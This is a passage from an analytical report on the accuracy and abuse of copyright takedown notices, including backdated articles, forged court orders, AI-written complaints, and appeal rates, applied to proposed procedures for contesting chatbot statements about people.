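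A few senders dominate the Image Search figures even without Miller. Seven of the 197 senders, including Miller, made 78.3% of the requests, so the other six made more than half of the requests she didn't send. The 36.8% figure therefore depends heavily on the habits of those six, and a sample from another six months might have given a very different rate. Notices in an Israeli study were also concentrated, with one organisation sending 65% of them. An audit of complaints about AI statements should report its results by sender as well as by request.

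### Errors that software can find

Instead of sampling, Seng used software to check about three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015. Software can check every notice for an empty field or a dead address, but it cannot determine whether a remix is fair use.

Nearly all the notices Seng studied contained the required signature and statements of accuracy and authority. But at least 5.5% did not describe the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% contained empty requests, named the wrong site or gave inactive addresses. Seng's percentages are shares of notices, whereas Urban and colleagues counted requests, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, both studies, using very different methods, found that senders made more mistakes in the details than in the formal declarations.

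Web forms probably explain part of this. Google's form rejects a request that lacks an email address and can require the sender to tick a box affirming good faith, but it did not stop people from giving the address of a page with hundreds of works. A form for contesting AI statements could likewise require the user's question, the chatbot's answer and a sworn statement without ensuring that any of them is accurate.

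Seng proposes that senders should have to validate their requests, and that providers should move those who keep making errors into a slower queue. This would be better at deterring companies that send thousands of requests a week and would lose business if the queue were slow. It would do less to deter someone who sends a single false complaint to hide a conviction, because that person has no record of earlier errors.

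### What "questionable" means

A questionable request is one that gave a trained reader a reason for doubt, not one that a court has found invalid. Urban and colleagues judged each request from the notice and the page, without hearing from either side, and did not attempt a full fair use analysis. They write that the requests "cannot be described as categorically invalid without further investigation".

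The method could also miss errors. The coders could not see the material for 26% of the requests in the main sample, mostly because the page was gone, and they assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If the material they could not see was the wrong work as often as the material they could, the mismatch rate would be about 5.7% instead of 4.2%. Google had also withheld some of the notices it rejected, as well as repeat requests for links it had already dealt with, so the remaining requests probably had a lower error rate than the full set.

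The 4.2% is therefore a cautious estimate of plain error, while the 28.4% is the share that a person should review before removing anything. News coverage often conflated the two. The dispute over this distinction predates the 2013 data. Freezenet's *EFF and Study Authors Refute PFFs 'Junk Science' Claims* quotes Sydnor, a critic of the 2006 audit, who complained that the audit could count a notice as "substantively flawed" even when it targeted indisputable infringement.

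### The critics' case

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline (2016) object that almost all the data came from one search engine and none came from YouTube or Facebook. They are right that nobody should quote 28.4% as the error rate of copyright takedown in general, and Urban and colleagues give the same warning. Madigan and Hartline add that a search engine has no uploader to alert, because Google collects the links itself. This makes the sample less representative of copyright disputes but more relevant to AI statements, which also have no uploader.

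The critics also suspect, with less reason, that the researchers picked subsets of special interest and called the sample random. The researchers drew the main sample from all the requests, and they report the only subset in the published results, Image Search, separately.

Nova Southeastern University published a longer attack on the study, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners*. The paper accepts that a sample of 1,826 requests can be enough to describe 108 million, but warns that the results could be off by as much as seven million. That figure is actually the top of the range that Urban and colleagues give for the number of mismatched requests, which is two to seven million. Their range is too wide because they applied a margin of 2.29 percentage points to every result, which is correct for a share near 50%. For the 4.2% of requests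 that were mismatched, the margin is about 0.9 points, so the range is roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million.

The Nova article also argues that the researchers should have drawn a new Image Search sample when they saw that one person had sent half of it. That would have been a mistake, because Miller really did send a large part of the requests, and researchers who redraw a sample until it looks normal will understate how much one determined person can do. It was better to report the rate with and without her requests.

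The critics have a good point about fair use. Cover versions generally require a licence, and courts have not held that remixes as a class are fair use, so the 7.3% figure does not measure the share of requests that targeted lawful material. But a provider still has to look at such material to tell whether it is lawful, and in 2016 an American appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal* that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice.

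The Nova article mainly criticizes the study for grouping clerical errors with abuse. The sender's motive makes no difference to the person whose page disappears, but it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. A better form may prevent a wrong address, while only a penalty or a careful reviewer is likely to stop someone who lies. The audits do not show how many senders were lying.

Google helped to fund the study through a gift to Karaganis's institute, and The Register (2016) called the result "a lobbying effort lightly disguised as a dispassionate intellectual exercise". The researchers state that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. Funding could hardly have affected judgements on simple facts, such as whether "The House of Usher" is a song by Usher, but it might have influenced judgements about fair use or poor identification, which make up most of the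 28.4%. Readers who want to check can ask the researchers for their coded data, although many of the pages it describes no longer exist.

In 2017, the researchers issued a revised report with two new appendices and minor corrections, and published the results in a peer-reviewed article, *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017). Its abstract puts the questionable share of Web Search requests at 31%, slightly above the 28.4% in the original report, and leaves the Image Search figure at 70%. It still describes these as requests that "raised questions". Peer review supports the method, but it does not establish that the requests the coders doubted were legally invalid. That would require a second team to judge the same requests independently, preferably a team with different sympathies.

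### What Google's removal rate shows

Google removed 97.5% of the links that copyright owners complained about in 2011 and 2012, and more than 98% in 2015. Microsoft reported a rate of 99.77% for Bing in the second half of 2018. Madigan and Hartline argue that Google could not have complied so often if senders had failed to identify the material. The Nova article similarly questions how 30% of requests can be bad when Google accepts 97%.

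A high removal rate doesn't show that the requests were valid, because a provider may have reasons to grant bad ones. Seven of ten Dutch providers removed a text that had been out of copyright for decades. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, for its article *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, that Google "probably over removes content" and that some services remove everything they receive a request about. Google can also delete a link to a page of search results without knowing which of the works on it the sender meant. The critics have therefore shown that Google acted on requests that identified works poorly, but not that it removed the right thing.

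The removal rate allows a rough check on how well Google screened the requests. If Google also refused 2.5% of the Web Search requests in 2013, it would still have granted about 91% of the questionable ones, even if every request it refused was questionable.

It was much stricter with Image Search, where it removed 58.8% of the links. If each link corresponds to one request, two things follow:

- Only 29.8% of the requests were free of doubt, so at least 29 of every 58.8 removals, or about half, came from questionable requests.
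- Everyone except Miller sent 47.1% of the requests. Even if Google had granted all of those, it must also have granted at least 22% of hers, although none of them was a copyright complaint.

Google's screening evidently caught many bad Image Search requests, but a person with no copyright claim still had a fair chance of getting a link removed and could try again as often as they liked.

Twitter removed material in response to 61.8% of its copyright notices in the second half of 2013 and 74% in the second half of 2015. Some smaller companies rejected more than half of the notices they received. These companies may have checked more carefully than Google did or received worse notices, but removal rates alone don't show which.

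### From unfounded requests to wrongful removals

The effect of bad requests depends on how many there are and how well the provider recognises them. Let q be the share of requests that are unfounded (1 − p in the earlier calculation of a provider's costs). Let a₀ be the share of unfounded requests that the provider grants, and a₁ the share of valid ones. The share of removals that are wrong is then

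q·a₀ / (q·a₀ + (1 − q)·a₁)

If 30% of requests are unfounded and the provider grants 97.5% of both unfounded and valid requests, 30% of its removals are wrong. A provider that refused half of all requests at random would remove less, but 30% of its removals would still be wrong. For a given mix of requests, the share of wrong removals depends only on the ratio between a₀ and a₁, the rates at which the provider grants the two kinds of request.

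If the provider reviews each request and grants 30% of the unfounded ones and 90% of the valid ones, the share of granted requests that are unfounded falls to 12.5% (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.63)). The table applies the same two policies to the rates from the audits. It treats every questionable request as unfounded, which overstates the problem in every row except the first.

| Share of requests that are unfounded | Wrong share of removals, no screening | Wrong share of removals, with review |
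|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (plain mismatches) | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| 30% (roughly the Web Search rate) | 30% | 12.5% |
| 36.8% (Image Search without Miller) | 36.8% | 16.3% |
| 70.2% (Image Search with Miller) | 70.2% | 44.0% |

In the last row, a review that catches 70% of unfounded requests still leaves nearly half the removals wrong, because unfounded requests far outnumber valid ones. A mechanism that attracts many unfounded complaints therefore needs to discourage them as well as review them.

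Review also leads the provider to refuse more valid requests. Of 100 requests in the 30% example, the provider wrongly grants about 29 without review and 9 with it, but it refuses 7 valid requests with review instead of about 2. Review therefore prevents about 20 wrongful removals and leaves about 5 more people with a false statement that the provider should have suppressed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the statements, since a false accusation of murder can do far more damage than the loss of a true answer about an unpaid parking fine. Letting refused requesters appeal would correct some of the wrongful refusals.

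### Why nobody knows the rate for AI statements

Without an archive of complaints about AI statements, researchers cannot measure q, which could be lower or higher than in copyright.

The error rate could be lower for complaints about AI answers because requesters have more information about their own lives than an enforcement company's software has about a file. The software behind the "House of Usher" request had probably only matched a word, whereas a man who complains that a chatbot calls him a murderer has usually read the answer and knows it is false. In many cases, it is also easier to judge whether a statement is true than whether a use is fair. Requiring identification and evidence, as OpenAI does, should also deter some people who have no case.

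However, the Image Search sample suggests that individuals make worse requests than professionals do. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were "even worse on average" than automated ones. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), which draws on its author's own experience, suggests that small-scale copyright takedown is much like takedown for defamation in countries where the law requires it. People with something to hide also have a strong reason to complain. The builder in Cardiff might gain customers if a chatbot stopped mentioning his fraud conviction, while a record company gains nothing from removing a Dutch e-book by mistake.

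Another risk is that one or two people could file so many requests that the overall error rate reflects them more than requesters in general. In six months, Miller submitted nearly a million requests to Google's services on more than 10,000 forms, most of them outside the copyright category. Someone using a chatbot to write complaints could produce as many with less effort, and each could contain a different, plausible story.

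The rate also depends on which complaints the rule allows. A complaint about a true statement is unfounded under Volokh's proposal but could succeed under OpenAI's broader grounds. A broad rule therefore makes q look smaller while letting people remove more true statements. An audit would have to record separately whether the statement was true and whether the request met the rule.

Checking whether a statement is true would take longer than comparing a song with a film. A coder could check the builder's conviction in court records, but might never find out whether someone harassed a colleague. The fairest approach would be to sort statements into true, false and unverifiable, and publish how the provider treated each group. Two coders should judge each case without knowing what the provider decided.

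Even a good audit would go out of date, because q depends on how accurate the chatbots are. Suppose people are ten times as likely to complain about a damaging statement if it is false. If a fifth of all damaging statements are false, about 29% of complaints will concern true ones. If better models reduce the false share to one in 20, the figure rises to about 66%, because there are fewer false statements to complain about but just as many people who want true ones removed. A provider that grants every request would then do more harm with an accurate chatbot than with an unreliable one.

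## False notices used to hide information about people

Some people send copyright notices about pages in which they own no copyright, because they want to hide something the pages contain about them. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied a random sample of 9,890 requests from the Lumen archive, made between May and October 2013, to remove pages on Israeli domains from Google Search. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 66% of the requests were about reputation, not copyright. Bar-Ziv gave parody videos and bad reviews as examples in a talk summarised in IPKat's *TILTing perspectives 2017 first part* (2017).

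Most of these requests came from one abusive requester, just as one woman dominated Urban and colleagues' Image Search sample. Of the real copyright requests, most concerned pirated software, at least 88% identified clear infringement, and only 5% probably targeted lawful material. The 66% figure therefore shows how heavily one requester can misuse a free form, but it is poor evidence of how many people do.

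Copyright Evidence's *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*, an entry in an online catalogue of research, adds that nobody filed a counter-notice in the period studied. It compares the reputation requests to European "right to be forgotten" requests. Israelis probably used the copyright form because it was the easiest one to find in 2013. The entry suggests instead that they used it because Google keeps a separate privacy form for Europeans, but Google only introduced that form in 2014, after these requests.

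The Israeli figures do not show how many of the disputed pages were true. Some people who misuse the form have a real grievance. *Contemporary Practical Alternatives to a "Right To Be Forgotten"* counts more than 800 copyright notices in Lumen that contain the word "nude". Some senders of such notices are trying to remove intimate images of themselves, and they may not own the copyright if someone else took the picture. Other senders clearly lied to hide accurate reporting.

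### Backdated copies of news articles

In the best-documented trick, someone republishes a news article on another website with an earlier date, then tells Google that the original was copied from it. A reviewer who quickly compares the two pages will find the same text and an earlier date on the fake, which makes the false claim look stronger.

Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use this method, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). That is about 0.2% of the 18 million notices in the archive at the end of 2021, but it includes only the notices she could recognise.

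EDMO's *Whitewashing the web* describes a series of complaints in Malta that targeted articles about the former head of Vitals Global Healthcare. Each complaint accused a real news outlet of plagiarising the complainant. Lumen's *What’s Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From “Crowdstrike”?* mentions another campaign, apparently coordinated and perhaps automated, against articles about a Russian Olympian. The Berkman Klein Center's *Clean Slate* (2023) summarises a Latin American investigation that described how convicted criminals were erasing news about themselves, often under false names.

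Some firms sell false copyright notices as a service, the best known being Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation company. Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered*, a forensic report, traces one case to the website noticias-mundo.com. In 2020, the site carried a backdated copy of a 2017 investigation by the Chilean outlet CiperChile into banana producers and stolen land, and a false copyright complaint followed. Eliminalia also registered other people's articles as its own with Safe Creative, a copyright registry, before complaining about them, so a provider that asked for proof of ownership would have received a certificate.

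### Forged court orders and attacks on competitors

People have even forged court orders, which should be much harder to fake than a claim of authorship. Eugene Volokh examined about 700 court orders that people had sent to Google over four years. He found nearly 200 highly suspect and confirmed 80 as forgeries, according to Harvard Law School. Some were real documents with the names clumsily changed. Others came from a company whose whole business was producing fake orders.

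Commercial rivals use false notices too. In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam over fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses (Google, 2023). Many of the addresses belonged to shops selling T-shirts similar to the men's own. The men had used at least 65 Google accounts, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). They were not trying to hide information about themselves, but rivals could misuse an AI contest mechanism in the same way. For example, a surgeon could pose as a competitor and complain that a chatbot's accurate account of the competitor's qualifications was false.

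### The Press Gazette removals

On 25 March 2026, the British trade publication Press Gazette published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys news websites and uses their reputations to promote online casinos. By 30 March, Google had dropped the article from its search results. *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that an anonymous sender using the name "US Hub" had accused Press Gazette of copying the sender's content "word for word". The supposed original was an article by another publication, The Verge. Google restored the investigation the next day.

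In June, a sender called DRF Corp filed a copyright complaint about a second Press Gazette article about Clickout Media, citing a Reddit post about casinos as the original, Ponsford reported in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*. Google removed the article from its search results and restored it by 2 July. Nobody has publicly identified either sender, and no evidence shows that Clickout Media was involved.

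Both removals lasted only days, but they came soon after publication, when most people would have been looking for the articles. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* makes this point about the first removal and suggests a chatbot may have written the notice. As a news organisation, Press Gazette could also ask Google for comment, which probably helped. The Helsinki Times (2026) complains that false notices kept its articles out of Google for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue. The missing pages included consumer guides, so that sender's motive may have been commercial.

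Google never told Press Gazette about the removals. People who work in search marketing noticed them. Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that DRF Corp had filed more than 10,000 requests, and that freelancers on the website Fiverr offer takedowns for as little as 20 euros each.

Waugh also quotes Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, who cites research suggesting that 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million copyright requests a day. Reading every request would leave each reviewer less than three seconds per request in an eight-hour day. According to Techdirt, a ten-second review would have caught the first Press Gazette notice. Giving every request ten seconds would take about 350 reviewers, which Google could easily afford. But a ten-second review would not catch a carefully made backdated copy.

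Google says the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. That is probably true, since film and music companies send so many requests, but a person who wants to hide one article needs only one removal.

### Who was caught, and what it cost them

| False claims | How they came to light | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Notices against articles about a solicitor | A search of Lumen for an odd phrase | None; sender unidentified |
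| Eliminalia's backdated copies | Journalists and Qurium traced the cloned sites | Exposure in the press |
| Forged court orders | Volokh's research in Lumen | Texas prosecuted one company |
| Notices against T-shirt shops | Google's own investigation | Injunction, no damages |
| Notices against Press Gazette | Search specialists missed the articles | None; senders unidentified |

The first case shows how a public archive can help investigators find false notices. Dan Neidle, who runs the British think tank Tax Policy Associates, was investigating false notices against articles about a solicitor who had been struck off, which means losing the right to practise. One notice called an article "completely infringing", which did not sound like a lawyer's wording. Neidle searched for the phrase in Lumen, the public archive, and found 180 notices with identical text from fake companies with names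 ending in "Media Corporation", but he still could not tell who had sent them (Tax Policy Associates, *The invisible campaign to censor the internet*, 2024).

Someone who copies an article and puts a false date on it knows their copyright claim is false, so even the strict reading of "knowingly" in section 512(f) does not protect them. They also risk a perjury charge by claiming to act for the copyright owner. In practice, though, a victim has to find the sender, get them before a court and have lost enough money to make the case worthwhile.

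Google had the money to sue and could trace the accounts, but its suit still took more than ten months. The two men never appeared in court. Google originally asked for damages, but by the time it sought a default judgment it wanted only an end to the notices, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California permanently barred the men from sending false notices, creating Google accounts or using Google products to promote their websites. The men had already used 65 accounts, so the ban on creating new ones may not stop them.

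In 2004, the voting machine company Diebold had to pay $125,000 to students after sending takedown notices over leaked emails they had published, according to Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns*. Diebold was a well-known American company and had sent the notices under its own name. Even payments of this size would deter few anonymous senders. If one false notice in 10,000 led to such a payment, the average penalty would be $12.50 per notice, less than the freelancers on Fiverr charge.

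Plagiarism Today expects AI to weaken section 512(f) further, because a sender who lets software write and send notices can blame the software for any false statement, and it is hard to prove the sender knew it was false. Radsch wants prosecutors to enforce the criminal penalty, and she has found no case in which they used it against someone who targeted journalists.

### Complaints written with AI

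Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles complaints about many of the largest technology companies. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and that many of the people complaining had used AI. The regulator warns that AI-written complaints can often be "inaccurate or invalid". Contacts rose to 60% above their 2024 level in the first months of 2026, and other European regulators are seeing the same trend, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026).

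Complaints can surge without a surge in abuse. Of the Irish cases, 3,385 went on to the formal complaint procedure, 27% more than the year before. That is about 720 more complaints from about 5,070 more cases, or one in seven. In 2024, almost one case in four had become a complaint. So the average case was less likely to become a formal complaint, but hundreds more people had a complaint that the regulator thought it should examine. The comparison is rough, because "cases" include requests for advice, and the regulator does not report how many people used AI.

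The Greek regulator also sees both benefits and drawbacks in AI tools. Koumpouras (2026) reports in *Αρχή Προστασίας Δεδομένων*, a Greek news report, that the regulator describes them as potentially useful for organising and wording a complaint. Someone who struggles to write a formal letter may be able to complain about a false accusation for the first time.

The extra volume still slowed the Irish regulator's responses. The regulator closed 11,734 cases in 2025, about 4,400 fewer than it received. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the commissioners advise people to send "something short and to the point". A company that receives long, AI-written complaints about its chatbot has the same problem, but unlike a regulator, it can clear its backlog by granting them all.

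The Irish regulator formally rejected or dismissed only 53 cases in 2025, some of them from people who wanted to erase newspaper reports of their criminal convictions. Such requests aren't necessarily abuse either. A person who admits a conviction and asks whether the report should stay online is making an honest request, even if the answer is no, whereas the senders of backdated copies lied to avoid that question.

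AI also makes organised abuse harder to spot. Neidle found 180 false notices because they all used the same words, but a chatbot could have worded each one differently.

### A true conviction reported as false

Someone who wanted a true AI statement removed would not need to clone a website. The builder in Cardiff could falsely write that the chatbot has confused him with another Peter Brown and that he has no conviction for fraud, which is the same message the caretaker in York could truthfully send.

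Ami Savir, an Israeli lawyer, was once in the caretaker's position. He had represented the Israel Bar Association in disciplinary proceedings against another lawyer, but Google's results made it look as if Savir was the one found guilty. WILMap's *District Court of Tel-Aviv, 49918-05-12, Amir Savir v. Google* explains that a Tel Aviv court held the website behind the results liable, but not Google, and ruled that Google must remove clearly defamatory results. A solicitor who really had lost the right to practise could send a chatbot company a complaint identical to Savir's, and the company would have to check the disciplinary record to know which complaint was true.

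Someone who can backdate a news article could also publish a fake correction and send the chatbot company a link to it as evidence. A false copyright notice might even be enough by itself, because an AI system that relies on Google's results may no longer find the only article about a conviction once Google removes it. No study has measured how often this happens.

Victims of false copyright notices usually discover the problem by searching for their own headlines. Google's results page may also show that it has removed something and link to the notice in Lumen. Other search engines can provide another clue. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole* reports that the foundation's article about a campaign to suppress reporting on a technology executive's arrest disappeared from Google but still came up on Bing and DuckDuckGo. Comparing chatbots might likewise reveal that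 one of them leaves out a conviction. But chatbots differ in the information they have and how they answer, so an omission would be much weaker evidence of suppression than a missing headline.

### Identity checks, evidence and public logs

Much of this abuse was possible because Google required so little from people who sent notices. Pedro Dias, who worked on Google Search for six years, told Waugh that it was "bonkers" not to check a sender's identity or whether the claim was legitimate. Radsch wants people who complain about journalism to supply evidence, and she suggests limiting how many claims a sender can file at once.

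An identity check would probably have stopped "US Hub" and DRF Corp, or at least forced someone to put a real name to the claim. It would also stop a surgeon from posing as a competitor. It would not stop the builder, because Peter Brown is his real name, but it would let a court find him if he lied. In most of these cases, there has been no sender a court could find and hold liable under section 512(f). Reputation firms should have to identify themselves as well as their clients, so that a provider can recognise a firm that keeps sending false complaints.

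These checks burden honest people. The caretaker would have to send identity documents to the company whose chatbot called him a criminal. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may be reluctant to give any company an address.

The forged court orders show that a provider needs to confirm documents with whoever issued them, but even a genuine document can mislead. In England and Wales, a basic criminal record certificate leaves out convictions old enough to count as spent. The builder's conviction dates from 2016, so he might be able to send a real certificate that lists no convictions.

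A demanding procedure can deter honest complaints as well as false ones. Suppose 70 of 100 complaints are honest, and new requirements deter 80% of the false ones and 20% of the honest ones. That leaves 56 honest complaints and 6 false ones, so the false share falls from 30% to just under 10%, but 14 people with valid complaints have given up. Limiting the number of complaints a person can send would do less harm, because few individuals need to send hundreds about themselves, but it would not stop someone who sends only one false complaint.

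Public logs have the best record of exposing abuse. Tewari, Neidle and Volokh all relied on Lumen, and Google says it shares removal requests with Lumen partly to prevent abuse and fraud. But a public log of disputed AI statements could hurt the people who dispute them. An entry recording that Peter Brown of York disputes a fraud conviction would put the accusation on a permanent web page, where search engines and chatbots could find it.

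A provider could publish the text of each complaint with the names removed. Neidle's search would still have worked, because he was looking for a phrase. But readers couldn't tell from this log whether the fraud conviction was real. To check that, an independent auditor would need the complaint with the names included and permission to compare it with court records.

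## Surveys and usage data on silence and appeals after removal

A wrongful removal does more harm if it makes the target afraid to post again, and it becomes permanent if the target never appeals. Researchers have asked people how they would react, or did react, to a takedown notice, and have counted posts and appeals. The results appear contradictory. In one survey, three-quarters of people expected to speak less after a notice, but Twitter accounts that received one posted only about 3% less.

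### How much people hold back

In March 2014, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney recruited 1,212 internet users through a crowdsourcing service and surveyed them on how they would behave in several imaginary situations (*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, 2017). In one, they personally received a legal notice, much like a copyright takedown notice, about something they had posted. In others, the government monitored the internet, a vague new law made it a crime to harass people online, or a friend posted about receiving a notice.

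After the personal notice, 75% of respondents expected to be less likely to "speak or write about certain topics online", compared with 62% for government surveillance and 39% for the harassment law. For the personal notice, 40% chose "much less likely". A notice also seemed to make the recipient's friends more cautious. While 81% said they would be more careful about what they said online after receiving a notice themselves, 76% said the same about hearing that a friend had received one.

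Penney's *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019) probably uses the same survey as his earlier article. The main percentages match, although the Stanford Center for Internet and Society gives the number of participants in the 2019 article's survey as 1,296. Penney calls the sample nationally representative in the 2019 article, but he had warned in the earlier one that it was not a random sample.

Answers about a hypothetical notice are weak evidence of what people do after a real one. "Certain topics" is also vague, so the 75% can include people who would stop posting links to pirated films, which is the effect copyright law intends.

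Penney later worked on a study of actual behaviour, *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2023). It covered 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received takedown notices from copyright enforcement bots, and more than five million of their tweets. The study used an interrupted time series, which compares behaviour after an event with the trend before it. The accounts posted 3.2% fewer tweets after a notice, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The average account's daily number of tweets had been rising slightly before the notice and declined slightly each day afterwards.

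Fear could explain this change, but an account is also more likely to attract a notice while it is posting a lot, and its activity might have fallen back anyway. The researchers also had not analysed the content of the tweets, so the missing 3.2% may include both lawful speech and links to pirated material.

The survey and the Twitter study conflict less than they seem to, because the survey's 75% is a share of people and the Twitter study's 3.2% is an average reduction in tweets. If three-quarters of account holders each tweeted 4.3% less and the rest changed nothing, the average would fall by 3.2%. A count of tweets also misses people who post as often as before but avoid one subject, and that subject may be what matters, as when a journalist stops writing about a litigious businessman.

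### How many people object

Penney also asked whether people would take legal steps to challenge a notice they believed was mistaken. Only 34% said they would, while 36% would not and 30% did not know. Among the rest, 81% mentioned the cost, 66% the time and 53% a wish to avoid trouble. About a third did not know how to challenge a notice.

Income made no significant difference to the answers, even though many people mentioned cost. Knowledge of internet law mattered more than any other factor Penney tested. Women were slightly less willing than men to challenge a notice. The published statistics imply that about 37% of men and 31% of women would have done so, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

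Surveys of people who have had something blocked give a higher figure. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes a 2020 report by the French Ministry of Culture, relying on a summary by the advocacy group Communia. In a representative sample of French internet users over 15, 33% had shared other people's audio or video on platforms, and 13% of those had at least one upload blocked. Among the people whose uploads were blocked, 58% challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded.

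These answers depend on memory, and people may remember a block they fought better than one they ignored. The group is also only about 4.3% of internet users, so a survey of 2,000 users would include about 86 of them.

Platforms' own records show far fewer objections. Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed more than three dozen providers and copyright owners for another part of their study, and platforms described counter-notices as rare. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* summarises figures that YouTube now publishes. Uploaders challenged about 267,000 (9.9%) of the removals that began with YouTube's public web form. They disputed only 0.51% of claims made through Content ID, which automatically matches videos against files from approved copyright owners.

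These rates measure different things:

- Penney's 34% covers only people who believe the notice is wrong. YouTube's figures include people who know they copied a film and have no reason to object.
- The French survey counted each person's most recent block, so someone with 300 blocked uploads counted once. On YouTube, the same person would count 300 times.
- Copyright owners leave the video up and take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of Content ID claims. Many uploaders lose little or nothing.
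- Penney asked about a legal challenge, which sounds more serious than using a platform's own dispute form.

Interviews help explain why people with a good case stay silent. Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021)* summarises research in which creators called the counter-notice "scary". Most were unsure what fair use meant, and the form mentions perjury. Others found the procedure confusing or pointless, worried about their privacy, or did not know they could appeal.

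People who understand the takedown system are better able to use it. A writer for the Columbia Journalism Review had a tweet removed after the television company Starz complained over an article about pirated shows, and he filed a counter-notice soon after he heard. A teenager who is emailed the same notice may delete the account instead.

### What it means to win

Uploaders won 67.42% of Content ID disputes in 2025, or about 8.7 million. When a claimant rejected a dispute and the uploader appealed, the uploader won 75% of the time.

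Uploaders won these disputes without a ruling from a neutral judge. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant has 30 days to review a dispute and that the claim expires without a response. For an earlier period, Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* attributed uploaders' wins to claimants releasing the claim or missing the deadline. Some of those claimants may have been right but decided that a little-watched video was not worth the effort.

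Uploaders with a good case can also lose their appeals. A company that makes AI-generated videos claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). YouTube removed her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter.

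If uploaders persist to the end, YouTube restores the video and the claimant has to go to court. Only 10,698 claims reached that stage in 2025, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body, usually free of charge, whereas the laboratory scheme that Fiala and Husovec tested required a refundable payment. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision.

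Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the largest of these bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, accepted about 12,400 and decided more than 10,200. In 72% of those decisions, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. It could decide only 2,907 cases on their merits.

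| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All types | 2,907 | 59% |

Counting the default decisions as reversals would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%. Earlier headline figures also included cases decided on grounds other than a platform's error. For example, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society reported that the appeals centre had overturned platforms in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 decisions.

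*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a German dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a full legal review. Some of the researchers work for User Rights. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%, so users can win their case and still not get their post back.

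In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions, according to European Commission figures reported by Stieffatre for Agence Europe. Platforms' internal appeals are much more common but succeed less often. Users contested 165 million decisions that way, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

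These bodies' results show that independent reviewers often disagree with platforms about the cases users choose to bring. None of the results measure how well platforms handle statements by AI systems or copyright, which Appeals Centre Europe does not cover.

### Why a success rate is not an error rate

Uploaders dispute only one claim in 200 and win two-thirds of those disputes. Neither figure shows what share of all claims is wrong, because both depend on how people decide whether to appeal.

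Let e be the share of all claims that are wrong. Let w be the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute, and r the share of correct claims that they dispute. If every dispute ended with the right result, the success rate would be

s = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r)

YouTube's figures give s = 67.42% and an overall dispute rate of 0.51%. That leaves two equations with three unknowns, so many different error rates fit the data.

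| How much more often uploaders dispute wrong claims than correct ones | Wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Share of all claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No more often | 0.5% | 67% |
| 10 times | 2% | 17% |
| 100 times | 17% | 2% |
| 600 times | 100% | 0.3% |

The first row is unlikely, because people with a good case have more reason to dispute a claim than people without one. The last row would be right only if every wronged uploader objected, which is hard to believe given Penney's survey and the interviews with creators. The true error rate is presumably somewhere between the two. A rate of 2% would mean about 50 million wrong Content ID claims a year, and 17% would mean more than 400 million.

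More appeals would make the estimate less uncertain. In the French survey, people challenged 58% of their most recent blocks and won 56% of those challenges, so about 32% of the blocks were challenged and reversed. Another 42% went unchallenged, so even if every challenge was decided correctly, the share of blocks that were wrong could be anywhere from 32% to 74%. That range is still wide, and it relies on people's memories.

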